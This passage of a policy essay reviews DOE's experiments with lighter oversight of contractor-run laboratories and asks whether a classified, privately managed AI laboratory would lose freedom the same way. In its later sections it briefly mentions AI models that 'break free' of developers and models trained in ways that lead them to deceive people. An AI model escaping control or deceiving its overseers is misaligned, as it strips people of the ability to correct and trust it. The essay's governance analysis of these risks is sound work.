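GAO reviewed the experiment in 2014. By 2009, the contractor's operating requirements had fallen from 160 to 71. The plant replaced DOE's quality standard with an international one, and it closed its fire department and relied on the city's. A board of federal and contractor staff reviewed every new directive and rejected 235 of 370, some because they were irrelevant to a non-nuclear plant. Federal staff still concentrated on safety and security, but for lower-risk work they monitored the contractor's own systems. The field office could also dismiss outside auditors'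 findings, though it never did.

Honeywell could also now earn most of its fee through adequate performance, whereas before it had to exceed expectations to earn more than 60 percent.

A consultant hired by the plant estimated in January 2008 that the reforms had saved nearly $14 million in fiscal year 2007, or about 3 percent of the plant's $434 million budget. This is the only estimate, and it covers only the first year. It includes savings that came only "indirectly" from the reforms, which are hard to attribute because NNSA was also modernizing the plant and buying more parts from outside suppliers at the time. GAO examined the estimate but did not produce its own, and a field office official told GAO that nobody had repeated the analysis.

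Some of the saving may have come from oversight that didn't take place. The field office saved $936,000 that year by not replacing eight employees who left. In the same year, it lacked the staff to complete a significant share of its scheduled security reviews, according to a March 2008 report by DOE's internal safety and security inspectors. The inspectors still thought the new approach could provide enough oversight at a lower cost.

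Kansas City was an easy place to try this. It had no nuclear facilities and was in the lowest of DOE's four security categories for nuclear material, while Los Alamos had 13 nuclear facilities and was in the highest. Kansas City also had a single corporate parent with its own management systems, and decades of good relations with its federal overseers. In 2010, NNSA told Sandia and the Nevada test site to try similar reforms for non-nuclear work, and around the same time DOE cut its safety directives from 80 to 42. After the Y-12 break-in, NNSA paused some of these efforts and began replacing its own lighter security policies with DOE's.

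Honeywell won the Sandia contract in 2016. According to Physics Today, the laboratory's incoming director expected Honeywell's Kansas City practices to bring less intrusive oversight to Sandia. But the National Academies' 2020 panel found that one parent company's methods worked much better at a plant than at a laboratory, and that company was apparently Honeywell.

### Stanford's contract at SLAC

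SLAC, an accelerator laboratory in California run by Stanford University, is a closer test of what a research laboratory would do with more freedom. Its streamlined contract began in October 2016 as a three-year trial. Physics Today reported that it exempted SLAC from 25 of DOE's acquisition regulations and let Stanford approve contracts worth up to $25 million without DOE's advance approval, which had often taken weeks or months. SLAC also no longer had to justify awarding contracts under $250,000 without competition, and it could use Stanford's salary system without repeating the university's market analysis for DOE. DOE kept its order on running accelerators, for which Stanford had no equivalent.

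In its own 2019 assessment, SLAC called the trial very successful. The DOE Office of Inspector General's *Office of Science Contract Reform Efforts at SLAC National Accelerator Laboratory* (2020) reported no sign that the reform had increased risk. The auditors examined 18 subcontracts that DOE would have reviewed before the reform, worth nearly 22 percent of the contract dollars awarded in fiscal years 2016 to 2018, and found nothing wrong. They chose the 18 by judgment rather than at random, so the result may not hold for the other subcontracts.

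The auditors also concluded that most of the changes were administrative and that federal oversight had not materially changed. So the trial is good evidence that DOE can safely delete irrelevant clauses, but weaker evidence about what happens when a laboratory gains real discretion. The audit did not estimate how much time or money the new contract saved.

DOE went further with one change in 2019, when it permanently exempted Stanford from parts of its worker safety regulation and let SLAC follow California's rules instead. Local subcontractors knew the state's rules but not DOE's. Where California had no comparable rule, Stanford wrote other standards into SLAC's safety program, including the 2021 edition of a national standard for electrical safety. DOE continued to enforce all of these rules and standards.

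On December 27, 2022, a high-voltage shock severely injured the hands and face of a SLAC worker who was preparing an electrical substation for maintenance. DOE's enforcement office concluded that Stanford, which runs SLAC under contract for DOE's Office of Science, had committed five violations, four of them serious. DOE withheld $801,050 of Stanford's fee for that accident and other safety failings, and proposed no separate fine.

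The accident is not clear evidence against the exemption. The standards SLAC had adopted required accurate wiring drawings and regular audits, but the drawings posted in the substations were out of date and SLAC did not carry out regular audits. It had also skipped yearly checks of electrical work in the field, and managers had not acted on workers' suggestions for safer grounding equipment. Some of the neglect also began before the new contract, as SLAC had stopped convening its electrical safety committee in 2010.

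The accident is stronger evidence against letting a laboratory check itself. SLAC had audited its electrical safety program in 2013 and 2016 but missed the audit due in 2019, the last year of the contract trial. The inspector general's staff were examining the trial at about that time, but they mainly compared written policies from before and after the reform, which would not have exposed a missed audit.

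Federal inspectors returned in early 2026, at the site office's request, and watched 86 work activities. The Department of Energy's *Independent Assessment of Work Planning and Control* (2026) judged SLAC's safety framework "generally adequate" and praised how SLAC passed safety requirements on to subcontractors. But four subcontractor hazard analyses for a project to renew SLAC's utilities did not properly record that radiation was present. When a radiation specialist asked about this, a construction manager added a vague note in pen, and the people who had approved the documents never reviewed the change. Three years after the accident, the inspectors also still found problems with SLAC's system for checking its own work, called the contractor assurance system, including how often it assessed its work planning.

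DOE kept the SLAC reforms but did not extend them to other laboratories. *Energy Department Awards New Contract to Manage and Operate SLAC* announced a five-year contract from October 2017 that included provisions of this kind, and the safety exemption still applied in 2026. Moniz had required that other laboratories, including the weapons laboratories, be able to copy the model. Stanford's William Madia thought that laboratories without nuclear materials or classified work could easily adopt it and that the weapons laboratories would be the last to do so. By 2020, no other laboratory had signed such a contract.

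Outsiders cannot judge the milder trial at Fermilab, where DOE relaxed about six orders, because spokespeople for DOE and Fermilab declined to tell Physics Today what had changed.

### The Secretary's memorandum of March 2025

In early 2025, DOE's headquarters asked the laboratories how to make them more efficient, and all 17 directors signed a letter of proposals. Energy Secretary Chris Wright responded with a memorandum on March 21 that applied to every contractor-run laboratory. Wright (2025), in *Strengthening National Laboratory Efficiency and Mission Execution*, told DOE to make three changes immediately:

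- Raise the limit for delegated authority over construction and equipment projects from $50 million to $300 million, and require fewer independent reviews of projects costing up to $1 billion.
- Make wider use of NNSA's "OSHA-Plus" framework, which adapts DOE's worker safety regulation to the hazards of each job, for subcontracted construction.
- Remove pay and benefits requirements from laboratory contracts unless the law required them or DOE needed them to track its pension liabilities.

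He also asked for a study of whether to drop construction labor agreements from the contracts, and for proposals to speed up the laboratories' work with outside partners.

The pay change is the sort of reform the panels had wanted. Zhang (2025), in *DOE Eases Regulation of National Labs*, explains that DOE had reviewed each laboratory's pay plans every year, including bonuses and relocation costs, and approved any changes. Under the memorandum, laboratories would make these decisions themselves and answer for them in annual audits.

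The safety change follows the same reasoning as SLAC's exemption. John Wagner, who directs Idaho National Laboratory and chairs the laboratory directors' council, told Zhang that builders unfamiliar with DOE's additional requirements were less inclined to take on its projects. Some of those requirements concern exposure to dangerous materials and may be irrelevant to an office building. SLAC's experience suggests that such a change can work, as long as someone identifies the ordinary construction jobs that do involve radiation.

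The change to project approvals involves the most money. A DOE order requires a federal official to approve a large project at several points, such as the choice of a design option, the final cost and schedule, and the start of construction. More expensive projects need approval from a more senior official, although each of these officials may delegate that authority.

| Estimated cost | Approving official under the order | What the memorandum changes |
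|---|---|---|
| $50–100 million | Head of the program office | Laboratory director may approve; DOE no longer requires most independent reviews |
| $100–300 million | Under secretary | Same, except that the law still requires independent cost estimates |
| $300–750 million | Under secretary | Independent reviews only at certain decision points |
| $750 million–$1 billion | Deputy secretary | Independent reviews only at certain decision points |
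| Over $1 billion | Deputy secretary | Nothing |

Suppose a laboratory wants a research building that it expects to cost $200 million. Under the order, an under secretary approves the design option, the budget and the start of construction, and outside experts review the project at least once a year during construction. With delegation, the laboratory director, who works for the contractor managing the project, can make all these decisions. The law requires independent cost estimates before the director approves the final budget and the start of construction, but most other reviews happen only if someone asks for them. If the building costs $240 million, the government pays the extra $40 million.

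In support of the new limit, Wagner argued that $50 million "doesn't buy what it used to" and that the process suited a new neutron source better than a new office block. Rising construction prices alone would have required some increase, but a sixfold increase goes well beyond that unless the old limit was very out of date.

Two weeks after the memorandum, the Department of Energy's *DOE National Lab and Nuclear Weapons Directors Voice Support* (2025) predicted savings of at least hundreds of millions of dollars. The director of Los Alamos expected to save tens of millions on projects such as office complexes. Sandia's director cited a planned $400 million facility, which is too expensive for the new delegation but might face fewer reviews. The director of the Thomas Jefferson laboratory reported that an approval that normally took six months had taken a few days. That approval is the only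 result in the press release, which otherwise contains forecasts and praise and was issued by the department that funds the laboratories.

### What had happened by July 2026?

Representative Marcy Kaptur and Senator Patty Murray, the senior Democrats on the subcommittees that write DOE's budget, asked GAO to investigate. They cited DOE tracking that showed 53 percent of its project portfolio missing cost or schedule targets. Those projects had gone through the old reviews, so the figure is evidence that DOE had a problem, but not that the reviews were solving it.

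GAO counted 80 active projects in January 2026 at the contractor-run laboratories and NNSA's other sites, with a combined cost of up to $65.5 billion. Of these, 41 were estimated to cost $300 million or less each, so together they would account for at most $12.3 billion, less than a fifth of the total. The memorandum therefore loosens control over about half of the projects but leaves most of the money under federal approval.

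DOE's offices responded very differently. In April 2025, the Office of Science delegated approval of 20 projects to the directors of nine laboratories. It kept control of eight others within the limit, for reasons including staff shortages at a laboratory, poor project performance and nuclear hazards. The directors still have to report cost and schedule data, and the office can take the authority back. The Office of Nuclear Energy delegated approval of two of its three eligible projects at Idaho.

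NNSA delegated none of its 13. Its lawyers advised that the approving role involves "inherently governmental functions", which only federal employees may perform. But in September 2025 the deputy secretary approved some changes of NNSA's own, which let it combine certain approvals and limit some reviews to those the law requires.

The lawyers' objection points to a difference between this reform and the earlier ones. When DOE stopped approving SLAC's mid-sized purchases, it returned a decision about how to do the work. Deciding whether a $200 million building is worth having, and at what price, is closer to deciding what the government wants. Under the traditional division of labor, the laboratory should manage the construction and a federal official should decide whether to pay for it. Officials at the Office of Science answered that the federal step was duplicative because laboratory directors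 were already reviewing the same documents. But a federal reviewer doesn't work for the laboratory and may notice different things.

The revision of the order was on hold in March 2026, partly because the deputy chair of the board that manages such revisions had left the previous June. DOE had no date for finishing it. The delay mattered less to the Office of Science, which has been largely exempt from the order since 2011 but says it follows the order's principles.

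GAO concluded that it was too early to tell whether the changes had worked. The 20 delegated projects will also provide limited evidence, because the directors had few major decisions left to make on most of them. By January 2026, 15 had reached the construction stage and one had finished. Only the other four still had final budgets to settle. One of the 20 is SLAC's utilities project, where the inspectors found the missing radiation warnings. Delegating approvals did not cause that lapse, which concerned daily work planning, but it gave the same management more responsibility for the project.

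The cuts to independent reviews may matter more than the delegation. In 2008, GAO credited frequent peer reviews with helping the Office of Science keep its projects on budget. Eight laboratory projects costing between $300 million and $1 billion were under construction in 2026, on schedules of about 5 to 12 years. Each would normally have a peer review at least once a year, but under the memorandum DOE would no longer require these reviews. The Office of Science had not yet decided when to make this change because it first wanted to see how the delegated projects performed.

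Neither DOE nor NNSA had set goals or measures for judging the reform. The Office of Science had not estimated how much money or time it would save, and planned to rely on each contractor's yearly evaluation. At GAO's urging, DOE agreed to compare streamlined projects with traditional ones of similar scope and complexity by September 30, 2027.

That comparison will probably make the reform look better than it is. The Office of Science did not delegate authority over some projects because they were already performing poorly, so the streamlined group started with fewer troubled projects. If ten sound projects go to laboratory directors and ten troubled ones stay with headquarters, the directors' projects will have fewer overruns even if it makes no difference who approves them. DOE could reduce this bias by comparing each project's performance before and after the change, or by matching projects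 on their earlier record as well as their size.

### Project Velocity

Wright's memorandum changed a few rules. A second effort, Project Velocity, targeted DOE's directives as a whole. It dates from a memorandum of October 17, 2025, according to Exchange Monitor's *DOE reviewing orders under “Project Velocity” to accelerate nuclear enterprise work* (2026), and covered roughly 80 orders. DOE later renamed it the Modernizing DOE Operating Directives Initiative and released the first set of changes on August 13, 2026.

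The directors of the weapons laboratories had argued for it at a conference that January. They said DOE had written many rules after particular incidents and then found them hard to remove. They wanted oversight to depend on risk, with more use of commercial standards where hazards are low.

Accounts of the first set differ on its size. Kaptur and Murray counted 50 directives, 46 revised and four canceled. Berkeley Lab (2026) counted about 58, of which 34 were in its own contract. Exchange Monitor's *Rebranded DOE initiative meant to review operation at national labs* (2026) also gives 58, but appears to have taken the number from Berkeley's notice. Most likely, Berkeley was describing the planned scope of the first phase and the two legislators counted what DOE announced, though they could also have counted related documents differently. On either count, the first phase covered well over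 half of the 80 or so orders under review.

The most specific public description of the changes comes from their critics. In a letter of November 20, 2026, which the Senate Appropriations Committee (2026) published, Kaptur and Murray asked DOE's acting inspector general to investigate. They objected to four changes in particular:

- *Reporting.* The legislators wrote that DOE had eliminated standardized reporting of injuries and other incidents. If each laboratory keeps records in its own way, headquarters will find it harder to notice that the same kind of accident is happening at several sites.
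- *Disputes.* They wrote that DOE had also removed formal procedures for resolving disputes. Without a set procedure, the outcome of a disagreement may depend more on who has the better relationship with headquarters.
- *Discretion.* Contractors would now make some key decisions that DOE used to make or approve.
- *Deadlines.* Federal staff would have less time for some reviews. This could stop an office from delaying a project by doing nothing, but it could also make staff approve things they have not properly examined.

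The last two are close to what the 2015 commission wanted, at least for low-risk work, but the first is not. The commission wanted DOE to judge laboratories by their results, and comparable accident records are among the few measures of results that DOE can use at every laboratory. If the legislators have described the change correctly, it makes performance-based oversight harder, even though DOE is promoting that kind of oversight.

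None of these accounts mentions a change to the rules on guarding secrets or nuclear material. The Department of Energy's *Energy Department Modernizes National Laboratory Operations* (2026) promised to maintain "rigorous safety and security standards" but did not describe any individual directive. DOE may have left security mostly alone, but its promise is too general to confirm this. Under a separate DOE proposal, many regulations would expire automatically unless the department reviewed and renewed them in time. Tri-Valley CAREs, a watchdog group near Livermore, objected to the proposal and said that it covered rules on nuclear security, classified information and whistleblower protection.

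### The dispute over safety and influence

Tri-Valley CAREs accepts the directors' account of how the rules arose, but argues that if DOE wrote a rule after a serious accident or security breach, that is a reason to keep it. The group points to more than 3,100 former Livermore employees who have filed claims for illnesses they blame on radiation or chemicals at work. The claims show how serious the possible harm is, but not which of today's rules prevent it. The group also did not know at the time of writing which orders DOE was reviewing, and it blamed DOE's secrecy for this.

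The Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board had a narrower complaint. In March 2026, it told Wright that it could not determine which safety standards it would review that year because DOE seemed to have changed how it revises them. It asked for a briefing and urged DOE to keep its normal process, in which safety experts comment on drafts, or use something comparable. The normal process takes about five months for one order. DOE revised or canceled at least 50 orders in ten months. It could have done this by working on many at once, but reviewers would then have had a great deal to read.

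Kaptur and Murray asked who had written the changes, whether contractors had proposed or drafted any of the language, whether DOE had consulted unions and independent overseers, and what safety analysis it had done. They also asked whether cutting costs was the main motive, and requested a briefing on the inspector general's plans within 30 days.

The Department of Energy had said in August that it had worked with laboratory leaders and subject matter experts and had removed outdated and duplicative requirements. It said it was acting on more than three decades of recommendations from Congress, GAO, the National Academies and others, and promised to preserve strong oversight and protections for workers and the public.

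The appeal to past recommendations is partly fair. Many panels asked DOE to simplify its directives, and the 2015 commission wanted people who knew the work to help write them. But the commission limited its main proposal to unclassified, non-nuclear work without high hazards, while DOE's announcement covers weapons plants as well as laboratories. The announcement also gives no estimate of the burden removed, an omission GAO had criticized in the 2010 reform.

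The contractors' influence is hard to assess because laboratory managers know best which rules waste time but also benefit when rules disappear. DOE could have balanced their advice with that of workers and independent inspectors, but its announcement listed neither group among those it had consulted.

### Will the changes last?

The March 2025 changes could easily be reversed. A new secretary could withdraw Wright's memorandum by issuing another, and DOE had not written the $300 million limit into its order. The Office of Science's delegations were also made by memorandum. Wagner told Zhang that laboratories had sought similar changes around the start of the first Trump administration but made less progress, which suggests that much depends on who is secretary.

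The rewritten directives should be harder to reverse, because a later secretary would have to reissue the old requirements and contracting officers would then have to put them into 16 laboratory contracts. For the same reason, the new freedom will arrive slowly. In August, Berkeley still expected to spend weeks or months updating its own policies and training to match. Local officials can also weaken reforms made at headquarters. Kimberly Budil, who now directs Livermore, told Physics Today in 2017 that when a site's contracting officer and headquarters disagree, "the contracting officer often wins."

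Congress could act sooner. Democrats take control of both houses in January 2027, and Kaptur and Murray are the senior Democrats on the subcommittees that write DOE's budget. Since 2011, each year's appropriations act has barred DOE from approving the budget or construction of a project costing more than $100 million until it has an independent cost estimate. Congress could add a similar condition to bring back peer reviews or standard injury reports without passing a separate law on laboratory management, and the president would have to veto a whole spending bill to stop it.

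The earlier trials suggest that a serious failure may threaten the reforms more than a change of administration. The Kansas City and SLAC reforms survived changes of administration, and SLAC kept its safety exemption even after the electrical injury. NNSA retreated from its wider reforms only after the Y-12 break-in. On that record, the new freedoms over pay and purchasing have a good chance of lasting, but looser rules for nuclear work could be withdrawn within months of the next serious failure, even at laboratories not involved in it.

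## Would a privately managed classified AI laboratory lose its freedom in the same way?

DOE's latest reforms look most secure where laboratories do open work with low hazards. A laboratory building the most advanced AI systems for the US government would do secret work, and many of its supporters think that work could be extremely dangerous. If the government funded the laboratory and classified its research, while a private organization employed and managed the researchers, it would divide roles as Los Alamos and Livermore do, so it might attract the same kind of oversight.

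### Who has proposed one?

The best-known early description of such a laboratory comes from Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher. In *IV. The Project*, a chapter of *Situational Awareness* (2024), he predicted that by 2027 or 2028 the government would have some kind of project to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds people at all intellectual tasks. He thought the military might employ the researchers, but expected something more like the Defense Department's relationship with Boeing or Lockheed Martin, perhaps a joint venture between the government, AI developers and cloud computing companies. A few hundred researchers would move to a secure site, where they would face extreme vetting, constant monitoring and "reduced freedom to leave." He didn't specify most of the institutional details, including who would approve the project's hiring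 and purchases.

In November 2024, the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, made a "Manhattan Project-like program" to acquire AGI the first of its ten key recommendations. Its *2024 Executive Summary* (2024) recommends that Congress provide multiyear contracting authority and money for AI, cloud and data center companies. It also recommends a "DX" rating, which would give the project's orders for supplies national priority. The recommendation implies that companies would do much of the work under contract, but it does not mention a laboratory or name an agency to oversee one.

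Proposals differ on how much AI development the government should run directly. *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025) argues for deeper government involvement on security grounds, asserting that China has almost certainly penetrated all the leading American AI developers. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (2025) considers development under direct government control and proposes seven safety features for it. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) compares development by companies, a national project and an allied public-private partnership. It concludes that a national project may be the most secure of the three but would concentrate a great deal of power. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) lists how officials would create and control such a project as an open research question.

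Forecasters in *USG Role in Advanced AI Development* gave a 14 percent chance that a government-led consortium of laboratories would build the first AI system of a specified advanced level. They gave a 9 percent chance that a single private contractor would build it for the government and a 4 percent chance that a government laboratory would build it directly. Two more coercive routes were less likely or no more likely than that, with 4 percent for nationalizing a company partway through and 3 percent for legally compelling a company to do the work. These five government-led routes total 34 percent, so the forecasters thought it more likely than not that the government would not lead the work.

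There is political resistance too. According to Semafor, lawmakers in both parties reacted badly even to Senator Bernie Sanders's milder proposal for a government stake in the leading AI companies.

One proposal, the Federation of American Scientists' *A National AI Laboratory to Support the Administration’s AI Agenda*, does mention DOE's history. It recommends a new FFRDC under the Department of Commerce that would mainly evaluate AI models and support standards and export controls. Much of that work needs no classified information. An appendix notes that DOE's move from a "transactional" to a "systems-based" approach led to worries about lost flexibility and micromanagement. The panels had nearly the reverse complaint, since they objected to the transactional checking.

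Nobody seems to have published an analysis of what DOE's full record implies for a classified AI laboratory. The prediction below is an inference from that record, and its premises need testing before anyone relies on it.

### What the Genesis Mission sets up

President Trump's order of November 24, 2025, *Launching the Genesis Mission* (White House, 2025), compares its urgency and ambition to those of the Manhattan Project, but it creates a shared computing platform for scientists. It directs the Secretary of Energy to combine DOE's supercomputers, secure cloud computing and federal scientific data, and to use them to train scientific AI models and automate research. DOE must also write standard partnership agreements, settle who owns the resulting inventions, and vet the platform's users. The order does not establish a new laboratory, hire a contractor to build AGI, or change how the existing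 laboratories are managed.

A year later, the mission was still mostly a research program. The Department of Energy's *The Energy Department is Delivering on President Trump's Genesis Mission* (2026) counts 297 projects at 369 institutions, including one to speed up the licensing and construction of nuclear plants and another to simulate the electric grid. Partners had promised $2.5 billion in AI tools and computing. *Tech sector pours $2.4B in AI tools, compute credits for Genesis Mission* (Wilkinson, 2026) lists Nvidia, AMD, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google among them.

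Two smaller steps come closer to the hypothetical laboratory. In its December 2025 *Request for Information (RFI) on Partnerships for Transformational Artificial Intelligence Models*, DOE's Office of Science asked, among other things, whether the department could use "other transactions", agreements outside the ordinary procurement rules, to get around barriers in its standard terms for joint research. NNSA separately asked companies and universities for ideas about developing AI on classified systems and about "partnership models", with answers due in January 2026.

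These were only requests for ideas, but the type of agreement could matter a lot. Under a management and operating contract, an AI laboratory would probably start with a long list of DOE directives. Under another type of agreement, DOE would have to decide which of those requirements to include.

### The argument from DOE's record

The prediction rests on four premises:

1. The sponsor answers to Congress and the public when the laboratory fails.
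2. The sponsor can check whether the laboratory followed the rules more easily than it can judge the research.
3. After a failure, the sponsor therefore adds rules.
4. The sponsor seldom removes rules.

If all four hold, the laboratory's freedom shrinks over time, even if each rule looked reasonable when the sponsor wrote it and nobody wanted to micromanage.

The number of rules a laboratory accumulates depends heavily on how quickly its sponsor removes old ones. If the sponsor adds *a* rules a year and removes a fraction *d* of the existing ones, the total rises until removals match additions, at *a*/*d* rules. With ten new rules a year and 4 percent removed, a laboratory that started with none would have about 84 after ten years and would eventually approach 250. If the sponsor removed 20 percent a year, the total would never pass 50.

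These numbers are invented, and counting rules measures freedom only crudely, since one rule about who may access a model can matter more than fifty about travel. But the calculation corrects the argument in one respect, by showing that the premises predict freedom will shrink to some level and then stay there. That level could be tolerable if failures are rare or somebody regularly removes old rules.

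### Do the premises hold for AI?

A government sponsor would almost certainly have to answer for an AI laboratory's failures. *As AI models break free, White House works with firms* (Tucker, 2026) reports that lawmakers were already attacking the administration's "ad-hoc" AI strategy in August 2026, even though private companies were building the models. If the government were also paying for the work and keeping it secret, it could hardly blame the company alone.

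It is less clear that a sponsor would find it easier to judge an AI laboratory's rule-following than its results. The United States no longer tests warheads by exploding them, but a sponsor could run thousands of tests on an AI laboratory's model in a day. *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reports that the National Security Agency (NSA) already has a key role in the government's voluntary testing program. So a sponsor might know more about an AI laboratory's results than NNSA knows about Livermore's.

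However, a test can show that a model has become better at programming without showing whether it will behave well after deployment. The Federation of American Scientists argues that the United States still can't fully characterize how AI systems behave or what risks they pose. If a sponsor rewarded the abilities it could measure, managers might shift effort away from safety research whose results it couldn't measure, as in the economic model of award fees.

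The sponsor would also have trouble hiring people who understand the research. An agency must have the expertise to review an FFRDC's performance before setting one up, according to the Congressional Research Service. But new PhDs who join AI companies frequently earn twice the pay cap for most government workers, and senior researchers earn five times the cap or more, according to the Federation of American Scientists. People who can check badges and access records are much easier to find, so an office short of AI experts would probably end up checking those instead of the research.

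The evidence that AI failures lead to rules is recent and thin. Tucker describes the White House working with AI firms on secret safety measures as models "break free". The *Secure Artificial Intelligence Development Act of 2026*, a bill introduced in the Senate in July 2026, would make developers of the most advanced models give the NSA access to them, according to the law firm King & Spalding's *from voluntary engagement to mandatory access*. Both examples fit the pattern, but they concern commercial developers, and their timing does not prove that particular incidents caused them. Secret measures would also be harder to criticize than DOE's directives, which the panels could count.

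I think the premise that rules seldom go away is the least likely to hold in this setting. DOE officials had little to gain from dropping a rule. The overseers of a program racing China to AGI would have more to gain, because they would also be held responsible for delays. If a rule held up a training run for a month, the delay would be obvious and powerful people would object.

DOE's history suggests that such urgency protects freedom only while it lasts. According to the National Academies, the weapons laboratories turned to compliance as the Cold War ended. An AI laboratory might likewise keep much of its freedom during a race and lose it afterwards, once Congress had more time to ask about costs and accidents.

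### The problem of secrecy

The 2015 commission's main proposal for lighter rules excluded classified work, even though the weapons laboratories, which do most of DOE's classified research, carried the heaviest regulatory burden. A classified AI laboratory would therefore start in the category for which reformers had sought the least relief.

In 2019, NNSA and its contractors compiled a list of 91 burdensome requirements. The table below shows how many fell under each subject, according to the National Academies. The last column is a guess about what might carry over to a laboratory that has computers and classified information but no nuclear material.

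| Subject | Requirements | Likely at an AI laboratory? |
|---|---|---|
| Security, cybersecurity and information technology | 39 | Yes, and perhaps stricter |
| Safety, environment and emergency management | 26 | Mostly not |
| Personnel, project management and property | 19 | Yes, unless the contract leaves them out |
| Other | 7 | Unclear |

Security accounted for 33 of the 91 complaints on the list, more than twice as many as any other subject. The list counts complaints, not hours of work, so it doesn't establish that security rules take the most work. An AI laboratory would have no plutonium and so would avoid perhaps a quarter of these burdens, but it would still face the security rules, which are the largest group.

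Secrecy would also be harder to confine to one part of an AI laboratory. A weapons laboratory can put its nuclear work in a few buildings and run the rest under ordinary rules. An AI laboratory's most sensitive possession is its model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, because anyone who copies them can run the model. Researchers work with the weights, or with code that reveals how to produce them, in a large share of their experiments, so little research might be left under ordinary rules.

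Classification gives the sponsor control that isn't written into the contract. If every researcher needs a security clearance, a contractor with full authority over hiring still can't put anyone to work until the government clears them. The contractor also needs the government's agreement to bring in a visiting expert or install outside software on a classified network.

Lincoln Laboratory does classified work with almost no federal overseers on site, which is the best reason to doubt that all this must lead to micromanagement. An AI laboratory's sponsor could show the same restraint as Lincoln's. But Lincoln works on many different technologies, and losing the secrets of one would presumably do less damage than losing the country's most capable AI model.

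### How an AI laboratory would differ

The contractor might have far more bargaining power than DOE's contractors do, because a developer with large commercial revenue can survive without a government contract. According to The Cairo Review's *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?*, Anthropic supplied its Claude models for classified use but refused to allow their use for mass surveillance of Americans or fully autonomous weapons, and the Pentagon objected. Such disputes also hurt government agencies. In June 2026, parts of the NSA lost access to an Anthropic model after the White House imposed limits, according to DiMolfetta's *Parts of NSA lose Mythos 5 access after White House imposes limits* (2026).

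This bargaining power favors freedom, especially when the two sides first negotiate, but it could also backfire. The Cairo Review argues that a dispute over who sets the limits on military use is what makes nationalization plausible. Companies also want the government's business, and they contribute to the Genesis Mission in the hope of later revenue (Host, 2026, *Genesis Mission’s Unique Contracting Model Spurs Industry Contributions*). A developer that came to depend on a classified contract would gradually lose the ability to walk away.

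Commercial revenue could also create a conflict of interest. A company that sold its own models while running the government's AI laboratory would have a stake in the laboratory's findings about rival models. The sponsor would have good reason to inspect how the company separated its commercial business from the laboratory, which would mean more oversight than a university would need.

Ownership could also help the contractor. DOE owns its laboratories' land and equipment, so it can replace the contractor and keep everything else. Classified AI work already uses several arrangements:

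- Los Alamos planned to run OpenAI's models on its own Venado supercomputer, which was moving to a classified network, according to The Washington Times (2025).
- NNSA (2026) set up a cloud for secret nuclear weapons data with Amazon Web Services.
- NNSA (2025) asked private companies to build and power AI data centers on federal land at the Savannah River Site.
- CoreWeave, a cloud company, and the defense contractor Leidos planned to run CoreWeave's AI cloud inside secure data centers for intelligence and defense agencies, as Constantin (2026), in *CoreWeave & Leidos are building a classified AI cloud for US spies*, reports.

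If the contractor owned the weights and the computers, the government could not simply hand the laboratory to someone else, and government overseers would have fewer duties as landlords. But the government's national laboratories have supercomputers that can simulate nuclear reactions and other phenomena in detail that nobody else can match, and the results can train AI models, according to *A Security Perspective on U.S. National Labs’ AI Partnerships* from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a think tank. If the government also paid for the private laboratory's computers, the contractor would lose most of its advantage.

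AI researchers can quit more easily than weapons designers, who have few other potential employers and mostly stayed despite their complaints. Resignations at an AI laboratory would give managers and overseers an early warning that the rules had become intolerable. Some researchers care about this kind of freedom, since the Federation of American Scientists says that many top industry researchers have sought university jobs at drastically lower pay. This difference favors autonomy only if researchers have other places to work. A project that absorbed all the leading developers, or restricted departures as Aschenbrenner expects, would remove the warning. Overseers might also treat each resignation as a possible leak and add more security rules.

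Comparisons between laboratories gave the panels some of their best evidence. If there were only one laboratory, nobody could cite Brookhaven or Lincoln as an example of one that managed with less supervision. But a single laboratory would also avoid rules prompted by mistakes elsewhere, which DOE often imposed on all its laboratories. If each of 16 laboratories had a 5 percent chance of a serious failure each year, and every failure produced a rule for all of them, each would get an average of 0.8 new rules a year, compared with 0.05 for a laboratory on its own. The single laboratory would lose that protection if it belonged to DOE and had to follow rules written after accidents at nuclear plants.

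The risk of theft is the strongest argument for tighter control. No government can take back a stolen copy of a model, whereas DOE can clean up a contaminated building, though at great expense. Judging the laboratory by its results would not work for this risk, because a theft could not be corrected afterward.

The damage a theft could do also affects which security rules are worthwhile. If a theft would do $100 billion of damage, a rule that costs the laboratory $100 million a year in lost work pays for itself by lowering the yearly chance of theft by just 0.1 percentage points. Some very burdensome rules would pass that test. But nobody can measure a change that small, so officials could use this argument to defend almost any rule, including a useless one.

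Slow approvals would harm AI research more than most of DOE's work. A researcher whose experiments each take a day, and who needs each result before designing the next, can run 20 experiments in 20 working days. A three-day approval before each one would cut that to five.

The pace of AI development also makes rules obsolete sooner. DOE's electrical code took years to become outdated, but a rule that named a particular AI safety test could become pointless within months. A sponsor might respond by writing fewer rules. Officials might also give instructions by phone, case by case, which would be quicker but would leave the laboratory with no text to appeal to and outsiders with no written rules to count.

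These differences make the outcome at an AI laboratory less certain than at a new weapons laboratory, but not clearly better. The risk of theft is a strong and lasting reason for government control. The contractor's bargaining power and the researchers' freedom to quit favor autonomy, but the government could take away both.

### Is close control the purpose?

Many supporters of a government project would not see tight oversight as a defect. Aschenbrenner wants one largely because he thinks no chief executive should have sole command of superintelligence, meaning AI much smarter than people. He thinks the only proven chain of command is a government's, backed by courts and Congress. An essay in *War on the Rocks* (2025) argues that transparency is not enough and that AI developers should count as strategic national assets. Ackerman (2026), in *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies*, goes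 further and calls AI a weapon of mass destruction that oligarchs should not control.

On this view, DOE's record is not a warning, because a company should never have had the power to decide when to train or release a dangerous model.

Much of this is compatible with the traditional bargain. Deciding whether to build a system, who may use it and when to stop is part of "what" the government wants, and FFRDCs were never supposed to decide such things alone. A president could control the release of a model without federal officials approving the laboratory's furniture. Overseers who spend their time on such details may even have less time for the model, as at Y-12, where officials had plenty of reports and still left a broken camera in place.

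The harder part of the objection is that "what" and "how" are difficult to separate in AI. How a laboratory trains a model affects whether the model follows instructions or deceives people. An official who asks about training methods is asking about "how", but may also be asking the most important safety question. Aschenbrenner imagines a project that has ambiguous safety measurements and must decide whether to delay its next training run by three months while China catches up. Under the commission's formula, it is hard to say who would make that decision.

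So an AI laboratory probably can't have the full freedom over research methods that the panels wanted for DOE's scientists. The case for letting it make its own decisions is much stronger on pay, purchasing and ordinary experiments.

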